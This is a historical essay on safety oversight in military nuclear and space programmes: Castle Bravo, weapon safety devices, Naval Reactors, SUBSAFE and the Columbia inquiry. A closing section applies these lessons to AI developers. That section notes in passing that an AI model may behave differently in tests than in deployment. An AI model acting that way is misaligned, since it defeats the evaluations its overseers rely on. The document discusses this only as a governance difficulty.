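Many of the people from Rongelap suffered nausea, skin burns, hair loss or low blood counts, and Kunkle and Ristvet have no doubt that the exposure harmed their health, especially the children's. A week after the test, the military set up Project 4.1 to study the victims while treating them. Some Marshallese have concluded that the exposure was a deliberate experiment, but Kunkle and Ristvet checked the successive plans for Castle and found no medical study in those written before Bravo. The government's later decision to return the islanders to Rongelap after three years is harder to defend, because doctors had advised that they should receive no more radiation for at least 12.

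### What the Commission told the public

Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, gave the official account on 31 March. In *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954), he said that the yield had been "about double" the estimate and that the wind had shifted south of the forecast. He added that the islanders had seemed "well and happy" to him and that doctors expected no illness.

The yield was at least two and a half times the estimate. On 12 April Clarkson and Graves wrote that the wind forecast had been essentially correct, off by about ten degrees in the important upper winds. Air force weather officers complained that Strauss had put them "in a bad light". Early reports of a very narrow strip of fallout may have misled Strauss. But the Commission could have been pressed to explain and fix a faulty model, whereas a shift in the wind was bad luck. The complaints stayed inside the government,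 and the Bravo sections of the main radiation safety report remained classified until 1979.

Strauss also said that a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fortunate Dragon*, must have been "well within the danger area", which he described as a zone hazardous to ships and aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet place the boat about 25 miles outside it. They explain that the area existed mainly to stop foreign powers from measuring the bombs and had little to do with radiation, so staying outside it did not guarantee safety from fallout. All 23 of the crew were exposed, and the radio operator died that September. American doctors blamed his many blood transfusions, but he would not have needed treatment without the fallout.

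In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate the government's past conduct. According to the Department of Energy's *Roadmap to the Project*, which outlines the committee's findings, the Atomic Energy Commission said publicly that it limited secrecy to national security, but it also hid information on human experiments to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. Some classification guidelines protected the government's "prestige". In a chapter on the Department of Energy website, the committee explains that officials kept some of the classification rules secret.

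Those findings concern medical experiments, and the committee did not count the Marshallese as experimental subjects. But the findings show that the Commission's officials were willing to use secrecy to protect themselves, and the worry about "adverse criticism" in the Castle documents is similar. Before Bravo, budgets, politics and the desire for data did more visible damage to safety than secrecy did. Secrecy did most of its harm after the test, by keeping outsiders from learning what had gone wrong.

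### Nevada and the thyroid estimates

Fallout from Nevada was much thinner but reached far more people. It contained iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Cows and goats ate it on grass, people drank it in milk, and it collected in the thyroid gland. The National Cancer Institute's *NCI Releases Results of Nationwide Study of Radioactive Fallout from Nuclear Tests* (1997) covers 90 tests, each of which exposed Americans for about two months. *National Cancer Institute summary report about estimated exposures and thyroid doses received* (Hundahl, 1998) puts the average thyroid dose from all of them at 1 to 4 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. Children who drank milk from a family cow or goat could receive much more.

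The institute estimated that this would cause between 11,300 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers, with a central figure of 49,000. The range is wide because researchers had to reconstruct where fallout had landed and what people had drunk decades earlier, and because the risk from a small dose is uncertain. Nobody can check the estimate by counting patients. Richard Klausner, the institute's director, told CancerNetwork that people who were children at the time would develop about 500,000 thyroid cancers anyway. The institute had looked for higher rates in places with higher doses and found no pattern, but this is weak evidence against an effect because so many cases would occur without the fallout.

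Most of these cancers are treatable. The Las Vegas Sun's *Panel rejects screening for thyroid cancer* reported that nine in ten patients with radiation-linked thyroid cancer live more than 30 years after diagnosis. An expert panel found no evidence that mass screening would improve survival. A warning at the time of the tests would have been more useful than screening, since families could have avoided much of the dose by keeping children off fresh milk for some weeks after each test. Congress did not order the study until 1982, as the National Cancer Institute's *Questions and Answers on the NCI Fallout Report* (1997) notes, and the study took another 15 years.

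The advisory committee judged that the radiation had probably done less damage than "the initial secrecy, however well motivated" and the later failures of honesty, as quoted in FYI's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). That is hard to believe of Rongelap, but more plausible for people who received small doses and spent decades wondering what the government knew.

### The Commission's defence

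The Commission's main defence was the Soviet threat. Strauss pointed out that the Soviet Union had broken the American monopoly in 1949, tested a partly thermonuclear device in 1953 and probably begun work on it before the Americans began on theirs. The Commission could also plead ignorance, since very few large bombs had been exploded at ground level and scientists in the 1950s disagreed about whether small doses of radiation caused cancer.

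The task force also took precautions. It based its rules for protecting people near the explosion on the highest possible yield, which may have saved aircrews' lives when Bravo's yield reached that maximum. Aircraft searched for ships before each test, and an interpreter waited at a nearby base in case islanders had to leave. Graves and a colleague also cancelled a Castle test that might have been the largest American explosion ever. The device was already assembled on site, but Bravo's success had made its design obsolete.

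These are good reasons for testing and for some of the mistakes, but they don't explain why the islanders stayed where they were. In 1952 the same programme faced the same uncertainty and moved the people of Ujelang out of the way, which took one ship three days. It dropped the precaution after a single test that seemed to have gone well.

### What changed

The first pressure came from people outside the Commission's control. The task force learned about the *Fortunate Dragon* from the press, two weeks after the test. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes worldwide outrage and demands for a test ban. In May 1954, Marshall Islanders petitioned unsuccessfully for an end to the tests. In 1956, an American scientific committee on the genetic effects of radiation wrote that many thoughtful people wondered whether the number and power of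 the bombs were being kept to a minimum. In 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by thousands of scientists.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American tests moved underground, which removed most of the fallout. The treaty did not change who judged safety in the United States.

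That changed mainly because of reactors. Long public hearings in 1972 and 1973 had exposed technical disputes about reactor safety, and Congress also wanted to bring scattered energy research together. In October 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the Commission (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). From January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulated civilian nuclear power, while a separate agency took over research and promotion. The weapons laboratories went to the second agency, and in 1977 to the new Department of Energy. The reorganization separated regulation from promotion for civilian reactors, but nuclear weapons remained with the department that had to produce them.

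## Safety devices on American nuclear weapons

The Energy Department and the agencies before it built American nuclear weapons, the Pentagon kept them ready for use, and the two shared responsibility for their safety. A nuclear weapon must always explode when the president orders it to, and must never explode otherwise. These demands conflict because a switch that prevents an accident is also one more part that can fail in a war, and operating it may take time the crew doesn't have.

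A 1984 Pentagon directive asked for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report, quotes the directive. Three physicists wrote the report, which is usually known by the name of their chairman, Sidney Drell of Stanford University. The directive did not say who decided what operations required. The group that reviewed each weapon system was not an independent safety authority, because its chairman always came from the armed service that would use the weapon and most of its members usually reported to that service.

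### What the devices had to prevent

Early bombs carried their nuclear material in a separate capsule until the crew armed them, so a crash was very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s the United States began introducing "sealed-pit" weapons, which had the material inside and were ready for immediate use. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). A study the next year at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' electrical systems, described safety as "playing percentages". Its author, Carl Carlson, had trouble getting accident reports from the armed services.

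The nuclear core of a weapon sits inside a shell of ordinary high explosive, which has to go off evenly on all sides to start the nuclear explosion. In a crash or fire, the explosive is more likely to go off at one spot. A weapon is one-point safe if such a detonation blows it apart with almost no nuclear yield. The accident can still scatter plutonium, and the Drell panel reported that one typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres. Laboratories later developed an insensitive explosive that is much harder to set off by accident. It holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so the weapon has to be bigger and heavier.

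Electronic locks, known as permissive action links, were meant to stop people from using a weapon without authority. In 1960 members of Congress worried about who really controlled the American weapons stationed with NATO allies. Sandia had a switch that would stay open until it received a coded signal. Stevens (2001) recalls in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that the armed services insisted on changing the first word of the lock's name from "prescribed" to "permissive". President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons supporting NATO in June 1962.

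A lock and a safety switch both interrupt a weapon's circuits, but they should stop doing so at different times. Crews want to unlock a weapon as soon as the order arrives, while a safety switch should stay open as long as possible, ideally until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to a target. Sandia therefore kept the two systems separate, so that unlocking a weapon early would not also remove its protection against accidents.

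In 1972 Sandia developed a new electrical safety design, which puts the parts that set off the weapon behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can pass through the barrier only when two switches, called "strong links", are both closed. One closes only when it receives a particular signal from the operator, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight. The design also includes a "weak link", a part the weapon needs to explode, which is meant to fail in a fire before the heat can make the strong links fail.

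### Goldsboro and later accidents

This electrical design did not yet exist on 24 January 1961, when a B-52 broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The Air Force was then keeping some armed bombers in the air at all times in case of a surprise attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), an explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima.

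The breakup had some of the same effects on the bombs as a deliberate release. Cords attached to the aircraft pulled out safety pins, and one bomb's parachute opened. Its mechanisms began the arming sequence, but its arm/safe switch was still set to "safe" and it did not explode.

The other bomb fell without a parachute and broke apart on the ground. Its timer never started the high-voltage battery, so it was not close to exploding. But the impact turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "armed" and damaged the contacts that would have had to work for the bomb to explode. A crash could therefore move the same kind of switch that had protected the bomb that fell by parachute.

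Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Jones counted three failures among the bomb's four safety devices (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The four devices gave less protection than their number suggests, because several of them responded to the bomb leaving the aircraft and could all fail together if the aircraft broke up.

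A partial fix for these bombs was already available as a modification kit, but the Air Force had not yet installed it, according to Stevens, an engineer who later ran Sandia's nuclear safety department. After the crash, the bombs came off deployment until the work was done. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or since, for checking that weapons received safety modifications promptly. The planned modification removed the cords that had pulled out the pins. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, had wanted the cords removed in 1959 for operational reasons, so in this case the change he wanted would probably have made the bombs safer too.

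In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The high explosive in two of the bombs went off and spread plutonium over the countryside. In January 1968 another B-52 crashed near the American base at Thule, Greenland, and the high explosive in all four of its bombs went off. None of those six bombs produced a nuclear explosion, which is evidence that one-point safety worked.

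The Pentagon stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert after one crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. The Drell panel found in 1990 that no American weapon had scattered plutonium in an accident since then. Ending the flights may have done as much for safety as any device.

Accidents on the ground continued. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) centres on one in September 1980, when a technician working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket that pierced a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate.

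### The standards of 1968

Military requirements had long said that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must not exceed one in a million, usually without saying one in a million of what. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee through which the Pentagon dealt with the Atomic Energy Commission, noticed the problem. If the limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 could carry a total risk of about one in 100, which would have been politically impossible to defend. In 1968 Walske issued more exact limits:

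| Situation | Highest permitted probability |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation, before launch | One nuclear detonation in a billion weapon lifetimes |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions, before launch | One nuclear detonation in a million, for each weapon exposed |
| High explosive goes off at any one point | One chance in a million of a nuclear yield above four pounds of TNT |

Under the limit for normal conditions, the total risk for 10,000 weapons falls to about one in 100,000 over their lifetimes. The limit for accidents is looser because most weapons are never in one. If one weapon in 1,000 had a serious accident during its life, a one-in-a-million chance of detonation in that accident would add one in a billion to the average weapon's lifetime risk.

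The 1972 electrical design was meant to meet the accident limit of one in a million. Engineers were confident that a strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000, so two links that failed independently would both fail in fewer than one in a million. But if, to use an invented figure, one accident in 100,000 were violent enough to break both links at once, the risk would be about 11 times the limit. The weak link is meant to disable the weapon in such accidents.

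Nobody could stage enough test accidents to confirm such numbers. The Drell panel thought the calculations useful for comparing designs and finding the largest dangers, but said it was physically impossible to prove that a weapon met the limits in every situation.

### The argument over older weapons

Walske's limits became requirements for future weapons, but thousands of older weapons stayed in service. Sandia's engineers burned and crushed components and found that a damaged circuit could behave unpredictably. Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, concluded that bombs on alert aircraft needed the new electrical system.

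Sandia's own managers were the first to turn Peurifoy down. According to Stevens, some of them argued in February 1974 that asking for changes would imply that Sandia's earlier work had been imperfect. They also argued that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and they preferred to spend the money on research. That November, Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission anyway, proposing a ten-year programme to retire, modify or replace 11 types of weapon. He asked that, until then, these weapons be kept on quick-reaction alert only where national security absolutely required it.

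The government responded mostly with more studies. Donald Cotter, the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, had worked on the electronic locks at Sandia, but reportedly reacted angrily to an exhibit of burned weapon parts. According to a review by the Sandia engineer Richard Brodie, published by the National Security Archive, senior officials thought that because there had been no accidental detonation, they could study the problem further and improve the stockpile gradually as better weapons arrived. The Pentagon accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979, but modifications did not begin until 1984. A presidential task group called that delay "distressing", since the technical means had been known in 1973.

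The armed services had reason to be cautious about safety devices, because some had made weapons less reliable. Schlosser describes a mechanism in a Navy missile warhead of the 1960s that worked so badly that the Navy lost nearly all confidence in the warhead, and the laboratory eventually had to replace every one. The batteries for the early electronic locks also caused problems. Commanders who expected to have only minutes to respond to a Soviet attack could reasonably worry that a safety device might stop their weapons from working.

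Other choices are harder to defend. In Europe, ageing F-4 fighters carried the first bomb with the new electrical safety system, but the aircraft could not send the coded signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send it as late as practicable. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb, so the bombs stood on peacetime alert with one of their two main electrical protections disabled.

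In 1983 the designers of the Navy's Trident II missile had to choose between safety and performance. They could use the insensitive explosive in its warheads if they accepted a slightly smaller yield, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on a missile instead of eight. They chose the ordinary explosive to keep the full range and load, and judged the loss of safety insignificant because submarines and their bases kept the missiles away from the public. By 1990 the Drell panel was less sure, because the warheads surrounded a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate if a crew dropped the missile while loading it. The panel called for a review of whether to redesign the missile.

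The longest dispute was over the SRAM-A, a short-range missile aboard bombers waiting on the ground. A fire during an engine-start drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. Sandia had been warning of the danger since 1974. In 1988 its president took the matter to the under secretary of energy, and other officials then exchanged letters that Stevens calls evasive.

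In April 1989 Senator John Glenn, who was campaigning in New Mexico, happened to hear Peurifoy's briefing. He asked whether the new energy secretary knew about the problem and promised to raise it, but the missiles were still on alert a year later. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that Energy Department officials told a Senate committee in May 1990 that all the weapons were now safe, but that the laboratory directors' evidence undercut this claim. Days later the Washington Post revealed that the Pentagon had decided to leave the missile on alert. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off alert in June, and in July a joint safety study found the missile's nuclear safety inadequate.

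Stevens took part in this dispute and admits that others may read the events differently. But the Drell panel confirmed the main point, that warnings went back to 1974 and the missile came off alert only after the concern became public. The engineers who found the danger and the officials who put off dealing with it all worked inside the secret weapons programme. The programme had experts available for 16 years, but they could not order the missile off the aircraft.

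### The Drell panel's findings

In its December 1990 report, the panel praised the care the armed services took with their weapons but found that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. Only 52% of the stockpile had the 1972 electrical safety design, and only 25% had the insensitive explosive. New three-dimensional computer calculations also showed that some warheads carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than designers had believed.

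It blamed the way safety reviews were organised as well as the technology. For more than three years, the Energy Department's top weapons post had been vacant or filled only by an acting official. A one-star admiral chaired the committee that was supposed to raise safety problems, and some of its members were two-star officers, so pressing an unwelcome point could damage the chair's career.

The panel proposed teams of outside challengers for each weapon and an advisory committee that would report to the secretaries of defense and energy. It also wanted the Energy Department to chair the main weapons council whenever it discussed safety, to balance the military's interest in performance. These changes would have made warnings harder to suppress, but the two departments that built and used the weapons would still have made the final decision.

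The United States retired much of the old stockpile for other reasons as the Cold War ended. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an assessment from the mid-1990s, judged that every weapon the country then planned to keep was fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion. It also judged that retirements had resolved much of what had worried the panel. No one can know how long the remaining modifications would have taken if the Soviet Union had survived.

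### Good design or good luck?

No accident with an American nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used this record to compare two theories of dangerous technology.

High-reliability theory grew largely out of research on organisations that seldom have serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. It holds that people can run hazardous systems very safely if leaders put safety first, install backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where one failure quickly leads to another. Backups can make such a system harder to understand, and the people in charge have goals besides safety.

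Sagan searched the records for near misses with nuclear weapons and found many, even though these weapons had looked like a good case for the optimists. Everyone involved had a strong reason to avoid an accident, and no accident had ended in a nuclear explosion. The B-52 that crashed at Thule had been watching over the base's missile-warning radar so that its crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact meant an attack. If its bombs had exploded near the radar, this backup against false alarms could itself have produced what looked like a Soviet attack. Sagan concluded that the history supported Perrow's theory more strongly than the optimists' view.

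But a near miss can support either theory. The National Security Archive notes that at Goldsboro the arm/safe switch on the bomb with the parachute worked as its designers intended, but that the same kind of switch had failed in other incidents. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, attributed the escape to "the slightest margin of chance". The switch was a deliberate safeguard, so the escape was not entirely luck, but the bomb had come to depend on that one safeguard, which was known to be fallible.

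The number of accidents is also too small to show how safe the weapons were. Schlosser reports that, by the late 1960s, 23 weapons had been in fires without detonating. If each had faced a 5% risk of detonating, there would still have been about a 31% chance that none did. The record is therefore compatible with a risk 50,000 times Walske's limit. Confidence in the weapons had to come from their design and from tests of their parts, which is why the engineers objected so strongly when officials cited the absence of a disaster as a reason to wait.

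The Drell panel drew a similar lesson for the people who approved weapons. It wrote that however "successful—and lucky" the system had been, its record could not justify complacency. When people disagreed about whether a weapon was safe, the panel wanted the burden of proof to fall on those who said it was.

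## Reactor and submarine safety in the US Navy

The Sandia engineers who worried about the SRAM-A missile could warn the Air Force but could not order the missile removed from its bombers. The Navy's reactor engineers worked under similar secrecy and the same fear of the Soviet Union, but had much more power. Their record is the strongest historical evidence that a military programme can handle a dangerous technology carefully.

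### One office for a reactor's whole life

Hyman Rickover, a naval engineer and later an admiral, set up the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, usually called Naval Reactors, in 1948 to develop reactors for warships. The Navy would operate the ships, but the Atomic Energy Commission oversaw reactor research, so Rickover obtained authority in both. When he retired in 1982, President Reagan issued Executive Order 12344 to preserve the arrangement.

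The order, which the Reagan Library (1982) reproduces, makes one director responsible for naval reactors from research and design through construction, operation and repair to disposal. This makes it harder to leave a problem for somebody else. Admiral Skip Bowman, a later director, told Congress that a junior engineer who helps design a component is often responsible for the same system years later, when it is in service (*Statement of Admiral F. L. "Skip" Bowman*, 2003).

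The director holds a post in both the Navy and the Energy Department and can go directly to the head of either. The term is eight years, so officials who dislike a decision cannot easily wait for the next director. The two secretaries can end the term early only if they both agree. Under the U.S. Code, the order stays in force until the law changes, so a president cannot withdraw it alone.

Rickover personally chose every officer who entered the programme. The current director still interviews hundreds of candidates himself (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*), and the programme trains everyone who operates a reactor at sea. Captains of nuclear-powered ships regularly report to the director about their reactors.

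The director's power to shut down a ship's reactor follows from the authority to enforce safety standards and from the rule that the director must agree to the choice of operators, though the executive order does not mention shutdowns. In practice, a crew that fails its reactor safety examination can lose permission to run the reactor until it passes another, regardless of the fleet's plans for the ship.

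According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, Naval Reactors is responsible for both supplying the Navy with reactors and enforcing their safety standards, so it is not an independent safety authority. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same dual mandate. The civilian Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license the Navy's reactors.

The Navy probably did better partly because it would be the first to suffer from its own mistakes. Fallout from Castle Bravo landed on islanders who had no say in the test, whereas a naval reactor accident would endanger the crew and the ship. The director, Houston, also goes to sea, and led the trials of two new submarines in 2025. More than 50 countries and dependencies let the Navy's nuclear-powered ships into their ports, and a serious accident could close many of those ports.

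### The accident record

By December 2024 the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) was operating 97 reactors and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Bowman testified in 2003 that the program had never had a reactor accident, and none has become known since.

The programme compiled these figures itself. It also writes the annual report on radioactivity in harbours, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), which the director approves. According to the report, the whole fleet releases less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity near shore each year, less than the top inch of soil on a half-acre plot naturally contains. The Environmental Protection Agency's harbour surveys agreed with the Navy's, but the agency's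 latest was in 2005. Some states still do their own monitoring.

The main claim is credible because a melted reactor core would be hard to hide for decades from sailors, shipyard workers and foreign ports. Outsiders are much less likely to learn about minor mishaps, and Bowman did not say what counted as a "reactor accident".

The Navy's clean record does not rule out some risk of a serious reactor accident. If the true rate were one every 2,500 reactor-years, the Navy would still have had about a 5% chance of getting this far without one. American commercial power plants have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown at a large plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At that rate, the Navy would have had about a one-in-five chance of a clean record. The accident count alone therefore cannot show that the Navy did better than private companies under a civilian regulator. Naval reactors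 are much smaller than those in power stations, but they have to work on a moving ship and withstand battle shock.

### The loss of USS *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who oversaw the Navy's technical requirements for submarine safety, gave the official view in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

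*Thresher* had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that testing did not delay the submarine. About 14% of those joints were substandard, which suggests the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. Investigators think at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray then caused short circuits, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to rise by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air pipes.

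Mueller and colleagues report that samples from the wreck site show no sign that the reactor fuel released radioactive material. The loss of *Thresher* therefore does not count as a reactor accident, although the reactor's shutdown probably contributed to it.

The loss is also evidence about the Navy's institutions, because the Navy had accepted a lower standard for the parts of the submarine outside Rickover's control. The boundary of the reactor system was all-welded, while the seawater pipes had brazed joints that the shipyard would not wait to inspect fully.

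### SUBSAFE

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and in June 1963 it created the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. The programme aims only to keep water out and make sure that a submarine can surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and reactors.

SUBSAFE certifies a submarine's design, materials, construction and testing. Workers sign a record of each job, and the Navy keeps the records for the life of the vessel. Sullivan explains that the Navy cannot certify work without these records, even if the work was excellent. Whenever someone opens a certified system for repair, new signatures must confirm that it is back in its approved condition. Auditors check each submarine after construction or a major overhaul, and also audit shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own headquarters.

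Three separate offices must agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager looks after cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements and decides on any exceptions, and a safety office audits the work. Each can stop certification until its objection is resolved. The official who gives final approval for a new submarine also runs the submarine-building programme, so the check is not fully independent, but that official cannot simply overrule the other offices.

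The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS *Scorpion*, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. *Scorpion* sank after SUBSAFE began but was not certified, so the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The Navy had postponed the submarine's full safety overhaul and restricted its diving depth in the meantime. The cause of the sinking is still disputed, and Sullivan says the evidence points to something SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

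SUBSAFE cannot account for the whole improvement. Losses had already become rarer, with three in the 18 years after the Second World War, including *Thresher*. Even at that rate, the Navy would have expected to lose six or seven more submarines by 2003. Better navigation and submarines must have helped, but the drop is large enough to suggest that SUBSAFE made a real difference.

The programme also weakened over time. In the mid-1980s, after a series of faults in certified parts, reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who treated the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up a separate safety office in 1985 and tightened its audits. Annual staff training now includes a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Navy found this problem before it caused the loss of a submarine, whereas the Pentagon left the SRAM-A on alert until the press and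 Congress took an interest.

### The Soviet nuclear navy

The Soviet Union built about 250 nuclear submarines, most with two reactors. Nearly all used pressurized water to cool the core, as the American ones did, but the Soviet fleet's accident record was much worse.

| Submarine | Date | Accident | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-19 | July 1961 | A reactor lost its cooling water at sea and had no backup system, so sailors built a makeshift one in a highly radioactive compartment | 8 within weeks |
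| K-27 | May 1968 | The core of an experimental reactor cooled by liquid metal overheated, and radioactive gas spread through the submarine | 9 |
| K-431 | August 1985 | Workers refuelling a reactor near Vladivostok raised its lid too far, which set off a chain reaction and an explosion | 10 |

Soviet leaders were in a hurry to match the American fleet, and K-19 went to sea with known defects. No Soviet official had Rickover's combination of technical control, long tenure and power to refuse. The two navies also made different technical choices. Rickover tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf*, but replaced it with a water-cooled one after leaks.

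The comparison cannot separate the effect of safety institutions from other differences between the two countries. The Soviet Union had a weaker industrial base, relied more on conscripts and had more naval reactors. Its system also punished people who reported bad news. The evidence is uneven too, because the American figures come from the naval reactor programme itself and much of the Soviet record emerged only after 1991. As late as 1996, Russia's security service arrested Alexander Nikitin, a former naval officer, for treason after he helped an environmental group write about the Northern Fleet's reactors. The courts eventually acquitted him.

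But both programmes were secret and military, so secrecy and military control cannot explain why one did so much better. The American armed forces also did not always handle reactors well. In January 1961, a small Army reactor in Idaho, SL-1, went out of control when an operator raised a control rod too far, killing all three men on duty.

### What the Columbia board told NASA

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam, and cited the Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes as models of what NASA should have been doing.

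The board's main complaint was that the shuttle's managers controlled the schedule, the budget, the safety requirements and the exceptions to them. More than 3,200 of the shuttle's critical parts were flying with waivers, and NASA had not reviewed over a third of those waivers in ten years. In the Navy, the people who owned the technical requirements did not have to worry about the schedule.

Managers had also refused engineers' requests for pictures of the damaged wing, and in effect asked the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger. The board said that an organisation should have to prove that such a risky operation is safe. Naval Reactors, by contrast, asks for dissenting opinions, and when nobody disagrees, managers have to look for the flaws themselves. It had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, while NASA made little use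 of its own accidents in training.

The board recommended a technical authority that would set the shuttle's standards, be the only body able to waive them, and independently confirm that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board wanted engineers with the power to decide, and it noted that Naval Reactors did not merely hand safety to a group of inspectors. Its recommendation therefore conflicts less than it may seem to with Bowman, who told Congress that safety should be part of everybody's work and not belong to a separate department.

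The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that checks Air Force rockets before launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for these rockets, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The comparison appears to directly support government control, though the figures came from the corporation's own briefing and differences between the rockets may explain part of the gap.

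NASA had already begun to study the Navy's methods. The NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) appeared six weeks before *Columbia* broke up, too late to change how the shuttle programme worked. Rigour had not spread automatically within the nuclear establishment either. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for nuclear weapons and includes Naval Reactors, wrote in 2004 that many of the *Columbia* accident board's findings were relevant to the agency's own facilities.

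### How far the lesson carries to AI

Naval Reactors has far more time than an AI developer. Houston says that the reactor for the newest missile submarine took more than two decades to develop, whereas AI companies replace their leading models every few months. If certification took years, models would be out of use by the time they were approved.

Naval Reactors moved quickly in its early years, however, when reactors were new and the Cold War made the work urgent. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955, seven years after the programme began. Engineers had first run a prototype of its reactor on land in Idaho. This suggests that a young technology can advance quickly under strict control if people test it somewhere safe first.

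But Rickover's engineers understood the physics well enough to calculate how a reactor would behave. They could also choose designs that limited the damage from mistakes, such as reactors that tend to regulate themselves. Nobody can yet predict from an AI model's design what it will do in every situation, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. SUBSAFE works by checking that a submarine meets a known requirement, but no one knows how to write a requirement for alignment as definite as "this joint must hold at this depth".

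The Navy's methods are much better suited to protecting model weights. A developer can list who has access to the weights, require a signature for every change to the security system, and have outsiders audit the records. These tasks are demanding, but engineers already know what success would look like.

The space shuttle may be a closer comparison for alignment. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticised NASA for treating the shuttle as a finished vehicle when it was still experimental, so that managers got used to surprises and stopped investigating them. AI developers could avoid that mistake without first solving alignment. They could treat each new model as an experiment, let people with no stake in the release date decide whether to grant exceptions, and require proof of safety before release. None of this depends on military secrecy, so companies could do it on their own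 or under a civilian regulator.

Copying Naval Reactors itself would be harder. It has no commercial rivals, trains all its operators and keeps much of the technical expertise inside the government. Bowman's senior managers had an average of more than 25 years in the programme. Most leading AI experts, by contrast, work for the companies that a government office would have to control. Putting AI under the Pentagon would copy only the military part of the programme, and Rickover warned Congress in 1979 against treating any one part as the key to its success, because each part depended on all the others.

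## Missile defence fielded before operational testing

Rickover's engineers ran a prototype reactor on land before *Nautilus* went to sea, but the Pentagon put Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) on duty before doing much of its operational testing (testing under realistic conditions, with the real operators). GMD is meant to protect the United States from a small number of long-range missiles. A president and a defense secretary set public deadlines for the system, and the Pentagon's own testers recorded their assessments of it.

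### Hitting a warhead in space

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has followed GMD for two decades. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2024) explains that a long-range missile's motors burn for one to five minutes. The missile then coasts through space for up to 20 minutes and descends to its target in less than five. GMD attacks while the missile is coasting. Radars and satellites track the missile, and an interceptor flies from a silo in Alaska or California towards the point where computers calculate the missile will be. The interceptor then releases a kill vehicle, a small craft with sensors and thrusters but no explosive, which must find the warhead and destroy it by crashing into it.

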